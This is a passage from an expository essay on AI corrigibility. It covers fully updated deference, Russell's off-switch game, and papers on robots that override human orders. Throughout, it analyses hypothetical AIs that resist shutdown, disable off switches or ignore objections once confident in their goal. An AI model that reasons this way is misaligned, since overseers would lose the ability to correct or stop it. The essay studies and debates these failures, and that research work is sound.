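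The designers might reply that human behaviour could be ambiguous and still good. Perhaps people would do something that scored 70 by both U<sub>2</sub> and U<sub>3</sub>, so that the AI could learn nothing from watching them but would still defer to them. But the AI could then do the same thing itself and score 70 without knowing which function was right. As the better optimiser, it could probably find something that scored higher by both. The humans' advantage came from the conflict between U<sub>2</sub> and U<sub>3</sub>, so they lose it when a single policy does well by both.

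The last possibility is uncertainty that has nothing to do with human behaviour and that no evidence could settle. The AI then has no reason to defer to humans, since they know no more about the question than it does. Once it concludes that it has learned all it can, it acts on the average of the candidate utility functions, like the robot at the end of the office-supplies game. That average no longer changes, so the AI behaves as if it had an ordinary fixed one and resists correction for the usual reasons.

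These arguments imply that most of an AI's uncertainty is either uncertainty it can resolve for itself or uncertainty that doesn't affect what it does. The AI can still have reason to defer if only humans can supply the information it needs and they reveal it only through their decisions about whether to switch it off. Designers could try to arrange this, but they would have to maintain the arrangement even though the AI would benefit from finding another source.

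### The rule that the AI does not doubt

An AI that is uncertain about its goal still needs a way to tell which goal its evidence supports. Arbital calls this its meta-utility function, a rule that specifies which utility function is right in each possible world. In the 2022 exchange, Yudkowsky gave the very simple example of an AI that maximises staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. He added that nobody knows how to give an AI even that instruction.

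Suppose an AI with this rule has never seen snow, so it doesn't know whether it should make staples or paperclips. The programmers then realise that they wrote the rule backwards and try to swap the two products. Under the current rule, the AI should make paperclips if snow is white and staples if snow is purple. The corrected AI would do the reverse, so by the current rule it would make the wrong product in either case. Because the AI has no doubt about the rule that determines its goal, it resists the correction however uncertain it is about snow.

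Arbital uses T for the utility function the AI would end up with after applying its rule to all the evidence it could reasonably obtain. An AI that foresees T will resist changes to its rule for the same reason that an AI with the fixed goal T would resist changes to that goal.

More evidence won't help if the rule is wrong, as the earlier example of the AI that drugged people to satisfy them suggested. The blog post on the 2022 exchange describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has a reason to ask people about the colour, but nothing they say will persuade it that they don't want paperclips.

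*Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a short forum post, explains this by dividing the AI's task into two steps. First, the AI has to learn about the world, including what people value. This step is easier, and even a badly misaligned AI would take it, if only to deceive people more effectively. Second, the AI needs a rule that picks out the right utility function from everything it has learned. Aliens would update on evidence by the same laws of probability as we do, but would want their AI to have a different rule. The AI can't learn which rule its makers should have given it from any amount of evidence about the world.

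Promising to repair the AI and switch it back on may not make shutdown more attractive to it. A repaired AI could achieve a much better result than people would unaided, but the original AI would judge that result by T. If the programmers want to make the repair because T is wrong, the repaired AI will pursue something else, and by T this will probably look like a loss.

### Why the end point matters

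How much harm this does depends on T. If T matches V, the goal people really intended, they get 95 instead of 70 when the AI refuses to shut down in the example. If T is badly wrong, they might get 0. The AI behaves the same way in both cases, and is equally confident that it is right to resist.

Arbital accepts that anyone who could write a rule that reliably led to V would have reduced the alignment problem to building an AI with that rule. They could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked. They might not need to program it to be cautious. If they told it truthfully that the universe is fragile and that it would do much better after another month of learning, it would conclude that it should wait. Such a rule might also be far simpler than a complete description of human values.

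Nobody had such a rule. According to Arbital, as of 2017 critics had immediately found faults in every formal proposal. One informal suggestion was Yudkowsky's own coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly, but it didn't seem possible to write this as a simple function of what an AI observes. The page concludes that any rule people currently know how to write will probably lead to a T far from V. Until that changes, people will need to be able to correct the AI, and they can't rely on its uncertainty to make it accept correction.

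In 2022, Yudkowsky accepted that having an AI learn human preferences, instead of writing them all down, is progress towards an AI that can safely act on its own judgement, but denied that it is progress towards one that will let people shut it down. He argued that if programmers had the correct specification of an AI that acts on its own judgement but left out one line of code, the AI would not let them put the line back.

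The first of this argument's two main claims is better supported than the second. The first, that an AI will stop deferring once humans have nothing useful left to teach it, follows almost directly from the theory of the value of information. The calculations above support it, provided that the AI really can learn from some other source and that humans really are fallible. The second, that the AI will by then have the wrong goal, is a judgement about all the rules that anyone has thought of so far. Arbital doesn't prove it, and a critic could accept the first claim and still reject the second.

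### An AI that distrusts its own conclusions

Arbital argues that some uncertainty about goals is necessary, but not sufficient, for an AI to share its programmers' reason for wanting an off switch. It is necessary because an AI can't represent the idea that somebody guessed its utility function wrongly unless different functions can be right in different possible worlds. It isn't sufficient because the programmers fear that the AI will still be wrong after it has considered all the evidence, including the evidence that they want to turn it off. To share their reasoning, the AI would have to believe this about itself.

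It is hard to see how the AI's doubt about its own beliefs could make it defer. If it sees the programmers moving towards the button, it updates on that evidence and then treats its updated beliefs as the best available guide to action. If it knows what kind of mistake it tends to make, it can correct for the mistake and carry on. If it gives a 10 per cent probability to some error that it can't describe, it has no idea which actions the error would make better or worse, so the 10 per cent doesn't affect its choice.

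According to *Hard problem of corrigibility*, the AI should instead think of itself as unfinished, and of its programmers as an outside force that is trying to finish it and may have made mistakes along the way. If it calculated that some action had an enormous expected utility, it would suspect the calculation and show it to them. Even if it had predicted how they would correct it, it would still let them do so, in case the prediction was wrong. The page says the possible error "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over", and concedes that this is hard to formalise.

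This idea is attractive because it might have a simple core. Human values are full of detail, but the attitude of an unfinished agent towards its maker might be the same if aliens were building the AI, or if one AI were building another. An AI could try to work out this attitude by imagining that it was building a smaller AI, and was likely to make mistakes in doing so, and asking how it would want that AI to behave. If nobody manages to formalise the core, designers could try to instil it by training, but they would have trouble testing the result. An AI that seemed corrigible while it was less intelligent than people might reinterpret the principle once it became more intelligent than them. *Hard problem of corrigibility* therefore recommends treating the principle as a second line of defence behind more specific measures, such as a suspend button that the AI does not want to remove.

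Arbital's nearest thing to a model of such an AI is a decision theory puzzle called Death in Damascus. A traveller must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and one of the two cities will be fatal to her. Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, has told her that she will choose the fatal one. If she decides to stay, she has strong evidence that she will die in Damascus, so she should flee. But once she decides to flee, she has equally strong evidence that she will die in Aleppo. Thinking further about the warning doesn't help her, because Death has predicted that too.

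Suppose that survival is worth 100 to her and that Death is right 99 times in a hundred, so each city is worth 1. If she could also go into hiding and survive in misery, which is worth 30, she should do that and stop thinking about the cities. For a corrigible AI, any conclusion about its goal would be like one of the cities, and shutting down would be like going into hiding. It would regard the programmers' attempt to shut it down as evidence that any conclusion it went on to reach would be wrong, even one that took this evidence into account.

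So far this is only an analogy. Decision theories disagree about what the traveller should do. Some non-standard ones can represent her situation well, but it isn't clear that any theory offers reasoning an AI designer could use. She also has good reason to believe Death, because he predicts so well. An AI would need an equally good reason to distrust everything it concludes about its goal while still trusting the reasoning that tells it to shut down, and nobody has shown how to give it one.

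### What MIRI's researchers have said since

In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they partly regret presenting the problem as one about shutdown, and that "preference-learning problem" might have been a better name. They treat a press of the button as one more bit of information that the AI should use to adjust its preferences. They wanted an AI that would keep accepting such information, and would not remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences or manipulate people into giving it preferences that are easy to satisfy. It also should not work out where its learning will eventually lead, adopt that result immediately, and ignore the people frantically trying to tell it that they made a mistake. This last fault is the problem of fully updated deference, which they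 describe much as Arbital did.

The Arbital page ends with avenues for research, but Yudkowsky and Soares have become gloomier about finding a solution. They report that MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and that nobody had a really good idea. In another part of the resources, reproduced in the forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, they call corrigibility "anti-natural" because an intelligent agent solves problems by finding ways around obstacles, and a programmer who wants to stop it is an obstacle. They conclude that corrigibility may matter to researchers many decades from now but is not a realistic option for today's AI companies.

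This pessimism rests mainly on failed attempts and the lessons people drew from making them. According to the forum post, an earlier draft of the resources gave the technical intuitions gained from this work as the real reason for MIRI's strong confidence that the problem is hard. Those intuitions are some evidence, but they are far from a proof that no solution exists. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory. They know that current AI systems have no utility function that programmers can simply edit, and they compare their models to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere rolling down a frictionless slope. They think someone who can't solve the exercise is unlikely to do better with a real AI.

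Max Harms, unlike some of his colleagues at MIRI, has not given up on corrigibility. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that developers should make it an AI's only goal. He expects any grander preferences about the world, even ones that people agree with, to become distorted as the AI repeatedly improves itself. His proposal avoids the problem of fully updated deference because it doesn't rely on uncertainty. The AI would want to accept correction, so learning more about people would give it no reason to stop. Developers would still have to instil that goal correctly, and almost no experiments have tested whether they can.

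## The replies: why the end of deference may be acceptable

An AI that stops deferring does harm only if it then does something that people would have had good reason to prevent. Defenders of goal uncertainty argue that this need not happen, and some think it is unreasonable to ask a rational agent to defer forever. Russell replied to MIRI in October 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about the dispute in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* and published Russell's comments alongside Yudkowsky's responses.

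### An AI that has learned the right goal

Russell imagined an AI whose prior rules out people's true utility function, U\*, but includes a close substitute, U′. If the AI maximised U′, people would get at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they would get if it maximised U\*. He thought this would probably be "way better than their own unaided efforts". In Arbital's example with three utility functions, humans score 70 on their true utility function after shutting the AI down. If the AI would have scored 99.9, they lose almost 30 by shutting it down.

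The off-switch game supports this reply, because the human and the robot receive the same payoff. When the robot studied the human and then decided for itself with 99 per cent accuracy, each of them gained 0.48 per decision compared with waiting for her to decide, before any deduction for the study. If the robot's prior and its model of her are accurate, it overrides her only when it expects her to benefit, which is also why the self-driving car overrides the toddler.

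Alexander uses the word "sovereign" for an AI so good that nobody would ever want to stop or redirect it. A sovereign might ignore its off switch, but if the best version of a person really wanted it gone, it would shut itself down before anyone asked.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that even an AI that knows exactly what people want may lack some fact that they know. Suppose a demolition robot knows that knocking down an empty building is worth 10 to its owner and that killing somebody inside would be worth −1,000. It estimates a 3 per cent chance that somebody is inside, so going ahead has an expected value of 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −20.3. If the owner knows whether anybody is inside and never errs, letting her decide has an expected value of 9.7. The robot therefore defers to her even though it already knows her goal.

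Deference can therefore outlast the AI's uncertainty about what people want, which helps the defenders. But it lasts only while people are the best source of the missing facts. If the owner errs 5 per cent of the time, waiting for her is worth about 7.7 to the robot. Using a perfect heat sensor, with a penalty of 0.1 for each use, would be worth 9.6, so the robot would rather use the sensor and decide for itself.

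The first reply also depends on how likely the AI is to have learned the right goal. Suppose an AI that refuses to shut down is worth 95 to people if its goal is right and nothing if its goal is wrong. If shutting it down and managing without it is worth 70, they should want it to refuse only if its goal has more than a 70/95 chance of being right, or about 74 per cent. Russell compared the AI with people's unaided efforts, but people who turn off a faulty AI will probably repair it and try again. If doing that is worth 90 to them, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent.

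A small error in a utility function can also cause a loss much greater than 0.1 per cent. Russell's figure measures the loss in the outcome, not the size of the error in the function. Suppose people care about a thousand things and the AI's utility function leaves out one. They lose at most 0.1 per cent if each contributes a thousandth of the total, but they lose everything if the missing item is breathable air. Yudkowsky told Russell that an AI would destroy everything people care about if it maximised the goal it learned under any currently known rule. Neither man gave evidence in the exchange about how large a realistic learning rule's errors would be.

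### A prior that includes the right answer

Russell thought MIRI's argument misunderstood his proposal. He argued that an AI would fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour only if it was certain that people wanted paperclips, and that it could be certain only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He would give the AI a weak prior over many goals and let it converge gradually. While the AI could still gain information, it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more.

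Bayesian updating can raise a very small probability to near certainty, but it can never raise a probability of zero. Suppose the AI gives a probability of one in a billion to the hypothesis that people want to flourish, and otherwise believes that they want paperclips. Each thing it sees people do is ten times as likely if they want to flourish as if they want paperclips. After nine independent observations the two hypotheses are about equally probable, and after twelve the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of flourishing.

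Other defenders make a similar point about Arbital's worked example, in which the AI considers only U<sub>1</sub>, U<sub>2</sub> and U<sub>3</sub>, while people's real goal, V, may differ from all three. They reject that premise and suppose that V is one of the three. If the AI is then right that shutting down would be bad by V, people should be glad that it refuses. If it is wrong, it has made a mistake, and more capable AIs should make fewer mistakes. On this view, fully updated deference is mostly the familiar problem of a misspecified prior. These defenders accept that well-calibrated AIs may be at a commercial disadvantage, because developers will tend to select AIs more for getting things done than for having accurate beliefs.

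In principle, designers could make sure V is on the list by using a Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express and favours those with shorter programs. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, and even a rough version might be far too slow, but defenders regard this as a separate problem.

Besides having V on its list, the AI needs to know how people would behave if V were right. Otherwise it can't tell which observations support V. Alexander mentions that he rewrote his essay several times, and asks whether this shows that he likes writing and deleting essays. Suppose an AI starts out 99 per cent sure of the correct hypothesis, that he wants a finished essay, but its model of people makes each deletion twice as likely if he simply enjoys deleting. After seven deletions the AI thinks it more probable that he enjoys deleting,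 and after twenty it favours that explanation by more than 10,000 to 1.

This weakens the claim that an AI which wrongly refuses to shut down must have made a mistake that greater capability would remove. The AI watching Alexander has updated flawlessly, and a more capable one with the same model of people would only reach the wrong answer sooner. An AI's rule for judging evidence about goals partly determines what it counts as a mistake, so it could be wrong about V without ever finding an error in its reasoning.

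If a prior can lead an AI to learn what people want, designers might do better to let it learn before they give it any power, and then inspect the result. Defenders agree that they should, but would still have the AI keep whatever uncertainty remains, because it is unlikely to have learned everything before its release. Inspection also gives people a chance to find a bad rule without relying on the AI's willingness to be stopped.

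### Asking permission to keep observing

Russell also applied the off-switch game to the option Arbital added, in which the AI avoids shutdown and gathers more evidence. In his terms, the AI is considering doing nothing and continuing to observe. He asked what the issue is if this is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, perhaps by using scarce resources or blocking a train line, the AI can't be certain that the human will allow it, so it should announce its intention and let her decide.

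This works if the human never errs, because the theorem then covers any action the robot might propose, including studying her. If she sometimes errs, the robot may do better to study her without permission, as in the earlier example. Russell's question is also only about harmless observation, while Yudkowsky is worried about what the AI will do afterwards, when people will no longer be able to stop it.

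### Learning a goal instead of writing it down

Alexander had suggested that assistance games only move the problem up a level, because designers no longer have to write down people's preferences correctly at the first attempt but do have to write correct rules for inferring them. Russell thought this missed the point. He said that if somebody asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress, and that by Alexander's standard computer science would never have made any.

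The comparison is fair as far as effort goes, as Yudkowsky accepted. But Russell's imaginary programmer has a proof that the method works, and anyone who doubts a square root it produces can multiply the result by itself. Nobody has a comparable proof for a rule that learns human values. The most obvious way for people to check such a rule would be to watch what the AI does and object if it is wrong, but a fully updated AI no longer has a reason to heed the objection.

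Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether anyone knows how to build such an AI. Alexander had written that developers train modern AIs by rewarding good results, which leaves no natural place to insert uncertainty about goals. Russell replied that this applied at most to systems based on deep learning, and that future AIs might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. He pointed out that AlphaZero uses old-fashioned tree search. Yudkowsky conceded that developers can train some systems to pursue simple goals in fully understood environments. He said they could reward a system for producing certain webcam images, but didn't know how to make it pursue the real paperclips in front of the camera.

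AssistanceZero, which appeared three years later, gives some support to both Russell and Yudkowsky. It combines neural networks with search, as Russell would have hoped. But it plays in a simplified Minecraft where the researchers can check each block against a plan, which leaves Yudkowsky's question about real paperclips open.

### Starting close enough to the right goal

A more ambitious defence allows the AI to start with the wrong goal, if it isn't too far wrong. According to *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, some designs based on learning human values have a basin of attraction, meaning that an AI that starts close enough to full alignment will converge on it. Developers would then not have to get everything exactly right on the first attempt.

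Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made a similar argument about corrigible AIs, which Jeremy Gillen quotes in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a forum post from late 2025. An agent that has only a rough idea of what its overseer wants still knows that the overseer would like that idea to be more accurate. It would therefore help to correct its own errors and try to build successors that share the overseer's preferences more closely.

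But an AI will correct only what it regards as an error, and the paperclip AI would see an error in the colour but not in wanting paperclips. So an AI is "close enough" only if it already treats the important mistakes as mistakes, which is much of what its designers hoped to achieve.

Gillen's own objection concerns faults that developers can't see. He compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. They will soon find the leaks, but they won't learn how bolts that have rusted for ten years hold up in an ocean storm. An AI faces its equivalent of the storm after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. It may then discover desires it had no occasion to act on before, or abandon habits that had kept it well behaved. Gillen's human example is someone who consults an imagined mentor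 only when the mentor seems to know more. As that person learns, the mentor eventually becomes irrelevant.

He expects developers to fix the visible problems quickly and be left with faults that appear only under the new conditions. He reached this conclusion by imagining how different kinds of intelligence might go wrong, and he admits that deliberately searching for flaws can make the risk look larger than it is. Still, the ship example shows why somebody might want to keep the ability to correct an AI after it has passed every test and learned everything it can from its overseers.

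### Is lasting deference too much to ask?

In the discussion under Gillen's post, a commenter who had earlier written *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argued that critics were asking for a promise no good reasoner could make. The critics want a rational agent to let people change its goal indefinitely and never conclude that these people are confused or dishonest. The commenter would call an AI corrigible if it gives corrections the weight they deserve as evidence, and thinks such an AI will ignore people only if they make unreasonable demands.

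On this view, a Bayesian agent never becomes impossible to correct. People are extremely confident that the sun will rise in the east, but they would change their minds after a few mornings on which it didn't. Likewise, an AI that thought it had finished learning about human values should reconsider if it received about 30 bits of evidence against its view, which means evidence about a billion times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. An AI that had been a million to one in favour of its current goal would then be about a thousand to one against it, or would look for an explanation it hadn't considered. For example, it might talk to the frightened people at the switch, find that they weren't confused, and conclude that it had missed something.

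This is a good account of how an AI should treat surprising evidence, and it corrects any impression that a fully updated AI can't change its mind. But an attempt to switch the AI off may provide very little evidence. If the AI thinks its overseer errs 5 per cent of the time in either direction, the overseer is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely to press the off switch when the action is bad as when it is good, which is a little over 4 bits of evidence. An AI that began a million to one in favour of the action would still be more than 50,000 to one in favour after the press. Five overseers who made their errors independently could change its mind, but five who shared the same misconception would provide no more evidence than one.

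An objection that the AI has already predicted gives it even less reason to stop. Suppose it has studied people well enough to predict that they will panic when it begins its plan, and that they would do so whether or not the plan was good. Their panic is then no evidence about whether the plan is good, so the AI continues.

The AI could also listen to its overseer but refuse to give up control. The commenter's AI would still treat her as a source of data, but it might not leave her with a working off switch.

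Gillen replied that corrigibility was supposed to survive mistakes in the AI's design, and that an AI which becomes uncorrectable after enough updates lacks this property. He writes in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the AI in the original idea "somehow understands that it may be flawed", and that designers must make sure this understanding doesn't fade as the AI learns. He compares such an AI to someone who follows moral rules even when breaking one seems likely to do more good. Anyone who fully trusted their own judgement would break the rule, so the AI must never become fully confident in certain parts of its reasoning.

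He doesn't think this is logically impossible, because it is easy to write a toy prior that never updates on some abstract belief. Suppose an AI gives a 5 per cent probability to a hidden flaw in its learning rule, and believes that only its programmers will recognise the flaw when it matters. Its prior treats everything it can observe before then as equally likely with or without the flaw, so the 5 per cent never changes. If the flaw exists, the outcome is worth 0 without a working switch and 70 with one. If it doesn't, the outcome is worth 95 without the switch and 94 with it, because maintaining the switch uses a few resources. Disabling the switch has an expected value of 0.95 × 95 = 90.25, and keeping it has an expected value of 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 70 = 92.8, so the AI keeps the switch however much it learns about everything else.

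The toy AI defers only because its prior prevents it from learning what the programmers would recognise. A realistic AI would learn about their psychology, its own code and the history of other AIs, all of which bears on whether its rule has a flaw. Gillen thinks it would be an impressive achievement to keep a general-purpose reasoner uncertain about one subject while letting it become confident about others. The commenter is therefore right that ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't provide lasting deference, but wrong to conclude that demanding it makes no sense.

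### Information or insurance

All these replies assume that the AI will eventually learn good goals, or at least goals that people can persuade it to change. Goal uncertainty doesn't guarantee this. Designers still have to write a learning procedure that would reach the right goals given unlimited data. Many researchers became interested in corrigibility because they doubted that anyone could write such a procedure in time, and they hoped that a correctable AI would let people manage without one. To them, a defence that starts from a suitable prior assumes away the problem that made correction necessary.

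Someone who shares these doubts could still find goal uncertainty useful if AIs will take a long time to finish learning what people want. While an AI still has much to learn from people, it has reason to be careful and consult them, and researchers could use that time to understand human psychology better. If their understanding kept pace with AI, each generation of AIs might have a model of people good enough for its level of power. Keeping pace is more plausible over a short period, or if AIs do much of the psychological research themselves. Even then, this approach would mainly protect people from subtle misunderstandings. Even a fairly ignorant AI would know that people don't want to die, so uncertainty about human wishes is unlikely to be what stops it from killing them.

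Russell and Yudkowsky largely talked past each other in 2022 because they were considering different AIs. Russell had in mind an AI with a broad prior that was still converging on what people want. He thought MIRI's example merely repeated that an AI with a fixed, known goal won't want to be switched off. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that had finished learning under a faulty rule. He thought a good enough prior would produce a sovereign and leave corrigibility unsolved, because people still couldn't edit the rule. Alexander declined to say who was right. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments were sound if the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct, and Russell's were sound if it couldn't.

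The two sides disagree about what correction is for. In an assistance game, a press of the switch helps the AI learn its goal, so the switch loses its value to the AI once the AI can learn nothing more from a press. MIRI wants the switch as a safeguard in case the designers specified the learning wrongly. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they did, and a working switch would then save people 70 units of value, the switch is worth 7 units to them, before subtracting losses from mistaken presses. That value doesn't fall as the AI learns more, because the AI does all its learning under the rule that may be wrong.

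## What happens when the AI's model of people is wrong

Suppose an AI believes an action is worth either +10 or +2 to a person, with equal odds, when it is really worth −20. The AI expects acting immediately to be worth 6. It thinks she errs 5 per cent of the time, so it expects waiting for her decision to be worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. It therefore disables the off switch and acts, and she loses 20. If the AI had waited, she would have stopped it nineteen times in twenty, and her average loss would have been 1.

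She can't change the AI's mind by objecting. It is certain that the action is good, so it would interpret each press of the switch as a mistake on her part. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguished their robot from an indifferent one by its knowledge that its estimate of utility may be wrong. This AI also knows its estimate may be wrong, but it is uncertain only about how good the action is.

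Wängberg and colleagues showed that the robot's choice in the off-switch game depends on only five quantities: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the chance that the human judges correctly in each case. If the robot assigns zero probability to the action being bad, the human's skill at catching bad actions doesn't affect its choice, and any chance that she will block a good action is enough to make the robot override her. All five quantities are the robot's own beliefs, so the formula predicts what it will do even when those beliefs are false.

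A slightly wider prior would fix this case. If the AI assigned a 2 per cent probability to the action being worth −20, it would expect 5.48 from acting and 5.57 from waiting, so it would wait. It would do so at any probability above about 1.6 per cent. At 1 per cent it would still disable the switch, but it would drop the action if two people objected independently, whereas at zero it would go ahead however many people objected.

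### Obedience that fades with learning

Soon after publishing the off-switch game, Russell's group examined these errors in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). The paper studies a robot that receives an order at every step and may follow it or do something else. The human's reward is a weighted sum of features of the action, such as its speed or cost. She knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from her orders. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order it has just received.

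If the human always gives the best order, the ideal robot always obeys. If she sometimes errs, the ideal robot earns her at least as much reward as an obedient robot would, and it can earn her more only by disobeying. In simulations with ten actions, ten features and a noisily rational human, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed her orders only when they were the best available. When the human was more erratic, the robot learned more slowly, but its independence eventually benefited her more.

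MIRI predicted this loss of deference, but here the robot's model is right and the human benefits. Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong model. When the model left out features that the human cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and she could end up worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than one with the true model, and it still eventually benefited her as much.

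A self-driving car shows why a missing feature has this effect. Suppose a passenger orders it to travel at medium speed, but speed is the only feature in its model of her preferences. In that model, fast is best if she likes speed and slow is best if she dislikes it, so the car treats her order as a mistake. Adding a second feature, for how much the ride jolts her, would let the car make sense of the order. Suppose slow, medium and fast score 1, 2 and 3 for speed and 0, 1 and 4 for jolting. If each point of speed is worth 2 to her and each point of jolting −1, the three speeds are worth 2, 3 and 2, so medium is best.

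How the robot estimates the weights also matters. The ideal robot combines her orders with its prior. A simpler robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate, ignoring the prior and picking whichever weights make her past orders most probable. If its designers cap the size of the weights, the simpler robot follows her first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best. The ideal robot may not follow it, because its prior may favor a different action.

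The simpler robot is also unaffected by a wrong belief about how erratic a noisily rational human is. The error scales all its estimated weights by the same factor, which doesn't change which action scores highest. The ideal robot weighs the human's orders against its prior, so the same wrong belief can change what it does.

Milli and colleagues used the simpler robot's early obedience to detect missing features. The robot follows every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first it ever received. If it would have refused many of them, its model probably lacks something, so it obeys from then on. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

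The results come from simulated humans whose errors follow a simple formula, in a game where one step has no effect on the next. One finding still seems likely to hold more widely: a robot whose model is too rich can learn to ignore what is irrelevant, but if the model is too simple, the robot interprets what it can't represent as human error. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

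### Errors the AI cannot see

A robot can check its model of people only with the concepts its designers gave it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) explores this problem through a series of small games. In the simplest, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which.

In one game in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. Its prior over θ is right, and even learning the exact value of θ would not change its choice. In one game in twenty, the robot is faulty and θ = 1, so the human loses 50, which averages 2.5 per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she expects to lose however she plays.

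Carey then let her order a shutdown before the harm occurs. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the order. If the programmers hard-code obedience to that one order, she can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. This earns her 0.9 per game. But the faulty robot will take a route where nobody can order a shutdown, if one is available, because it knows that people sometimes order shutdowns by mistake.

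Two other fixes did little better. A large reward for shutting down made even a correctly designed robot shut down, so the robot achieved nothing. A simple version of utility indifference worked if avoiding the switch left the robot worse off, but failed if the robot gained even slightly by avoiding it, for instance by using the switch's parts for something else.

The theorems about the off-switch game and about obedience assume that the robot has the correct probabilities for what the human wants, so Carey's games don't contradict them. Carey chose the faults and payoffs to show that this assumption matters, so the games can't be used to estimate how often real systems would fail. He takes them seriously because people most need a shutdown button when the prior or the reward function has serious errors, and a button that works only without such errors would fail then.

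A wider prior could correct for the sign error. Suppose the robot allows that a programmer may have reversed the sign, and believes that 1 per cent of the time the human picks at random between ordering a shutdown and letting it continue. It would then obey a shutdown order if it put the chance of a sign error above about 0.6 per cent. For the same reason, it would no longer avoid the switch.

But the designers would have to anticipate sign errors and every other error that could matter. Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally hopeless, so real systems will use approximations, which can contain their own mistakes. The check Milli and colleagues proposed would miss some of these mistakes. In Carey's example, a human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats both as the same action. The robot predicts her choices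 with perfect accuracy, passes the check, and then always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders permanently.

Carey preferred a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The robot should have no incentive to remove or damage the module and some small incentive to keep it, even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but he didn't do so.

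### Mistaking indecision for error

An AI may include the right goal in its prior and still misunderstand how people choose. Wängberg and colleagues modelled a fallible human as someone who sometimes maximises her utility function and sometimes minimises it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that people who make mistakes are not trying to do as badly as possible, and that the robot in that model never learns anything about the human's preferences. The first objection doesn't affect the formula, which depends only on her error rates, but a robot that has to infer those rates from her behaviour needs a believable account of why she errs.

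Their own model is a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. The human's message is a set of choices between pairs of options. In their main example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates how much she would like each possible amount. It then proposes a new recipe and has the same three moves as in the off-switch game. Here the robot is uncertain because a few comparisons don't show what she would think of every recipe. Even with unlimited comparisons, it would learn only how she ranks the recipes, not how much she prefers one to another.

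Like the noisily rational human, she has trouble telling similar options apart. If one risotto is better than another by the typical size of her errors, she picks it about 84 per cent of the time. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot will leave such a person in charge only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility. Many machine-learning systems produce a single best estimate with no measure of doubt. A robot that relied on such an estimate would behave like the robot that is certain of U and override anyone who might make a mistake.

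Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deference in this model. The AI in the opening example was uncertain and still disabled the switch. Benavoli and colleagues also proved that, in variants of their game, the human has no incentive to lie about her preferences, so the robot doesn't have to guard against deliberate deception.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty*, Benavoli and colleagues describe another problem, which comes from forced choices rather than from either player. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between two answers, and they require a choice even when the answers seem incomparable. A person may then pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and the robot concludes that she is unreliable although she has made no mistake.

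This could end deference too soon. Suppose a person never errs about options she can compare, but she can't compare half of the pairs she sees and tosses a coin for those. When she sees the same pairs again, she reverses a quarter of her answers on average. A robot that attributes every reversal to a constant error rate infers that she errs about 15 per cent of the time. In the +10/−20 example, a robot that is 95 per cent confident values acting at 8.5 and waiting for her at only about 8, so it overrides her. If she is a perfect judge of that action, waiting would have been worth 9.5.

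Giving the robot more candidate goals would not help, because its mistake is in how it explains her answers. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say they can't compare two options, and would drop the usual assumption that a rational person can rank every pair. The robot could then distinguish a person who doesn't know which option is better from one who has no preference to report.

### When the AI knows something the human does not

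Deference can fail even if the AI's model of people is perfect. In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, again including Russell, gives each player private information. Both players still want the same outcome, and the human is rational.

In their main example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. She doesn't know which it is. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

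| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

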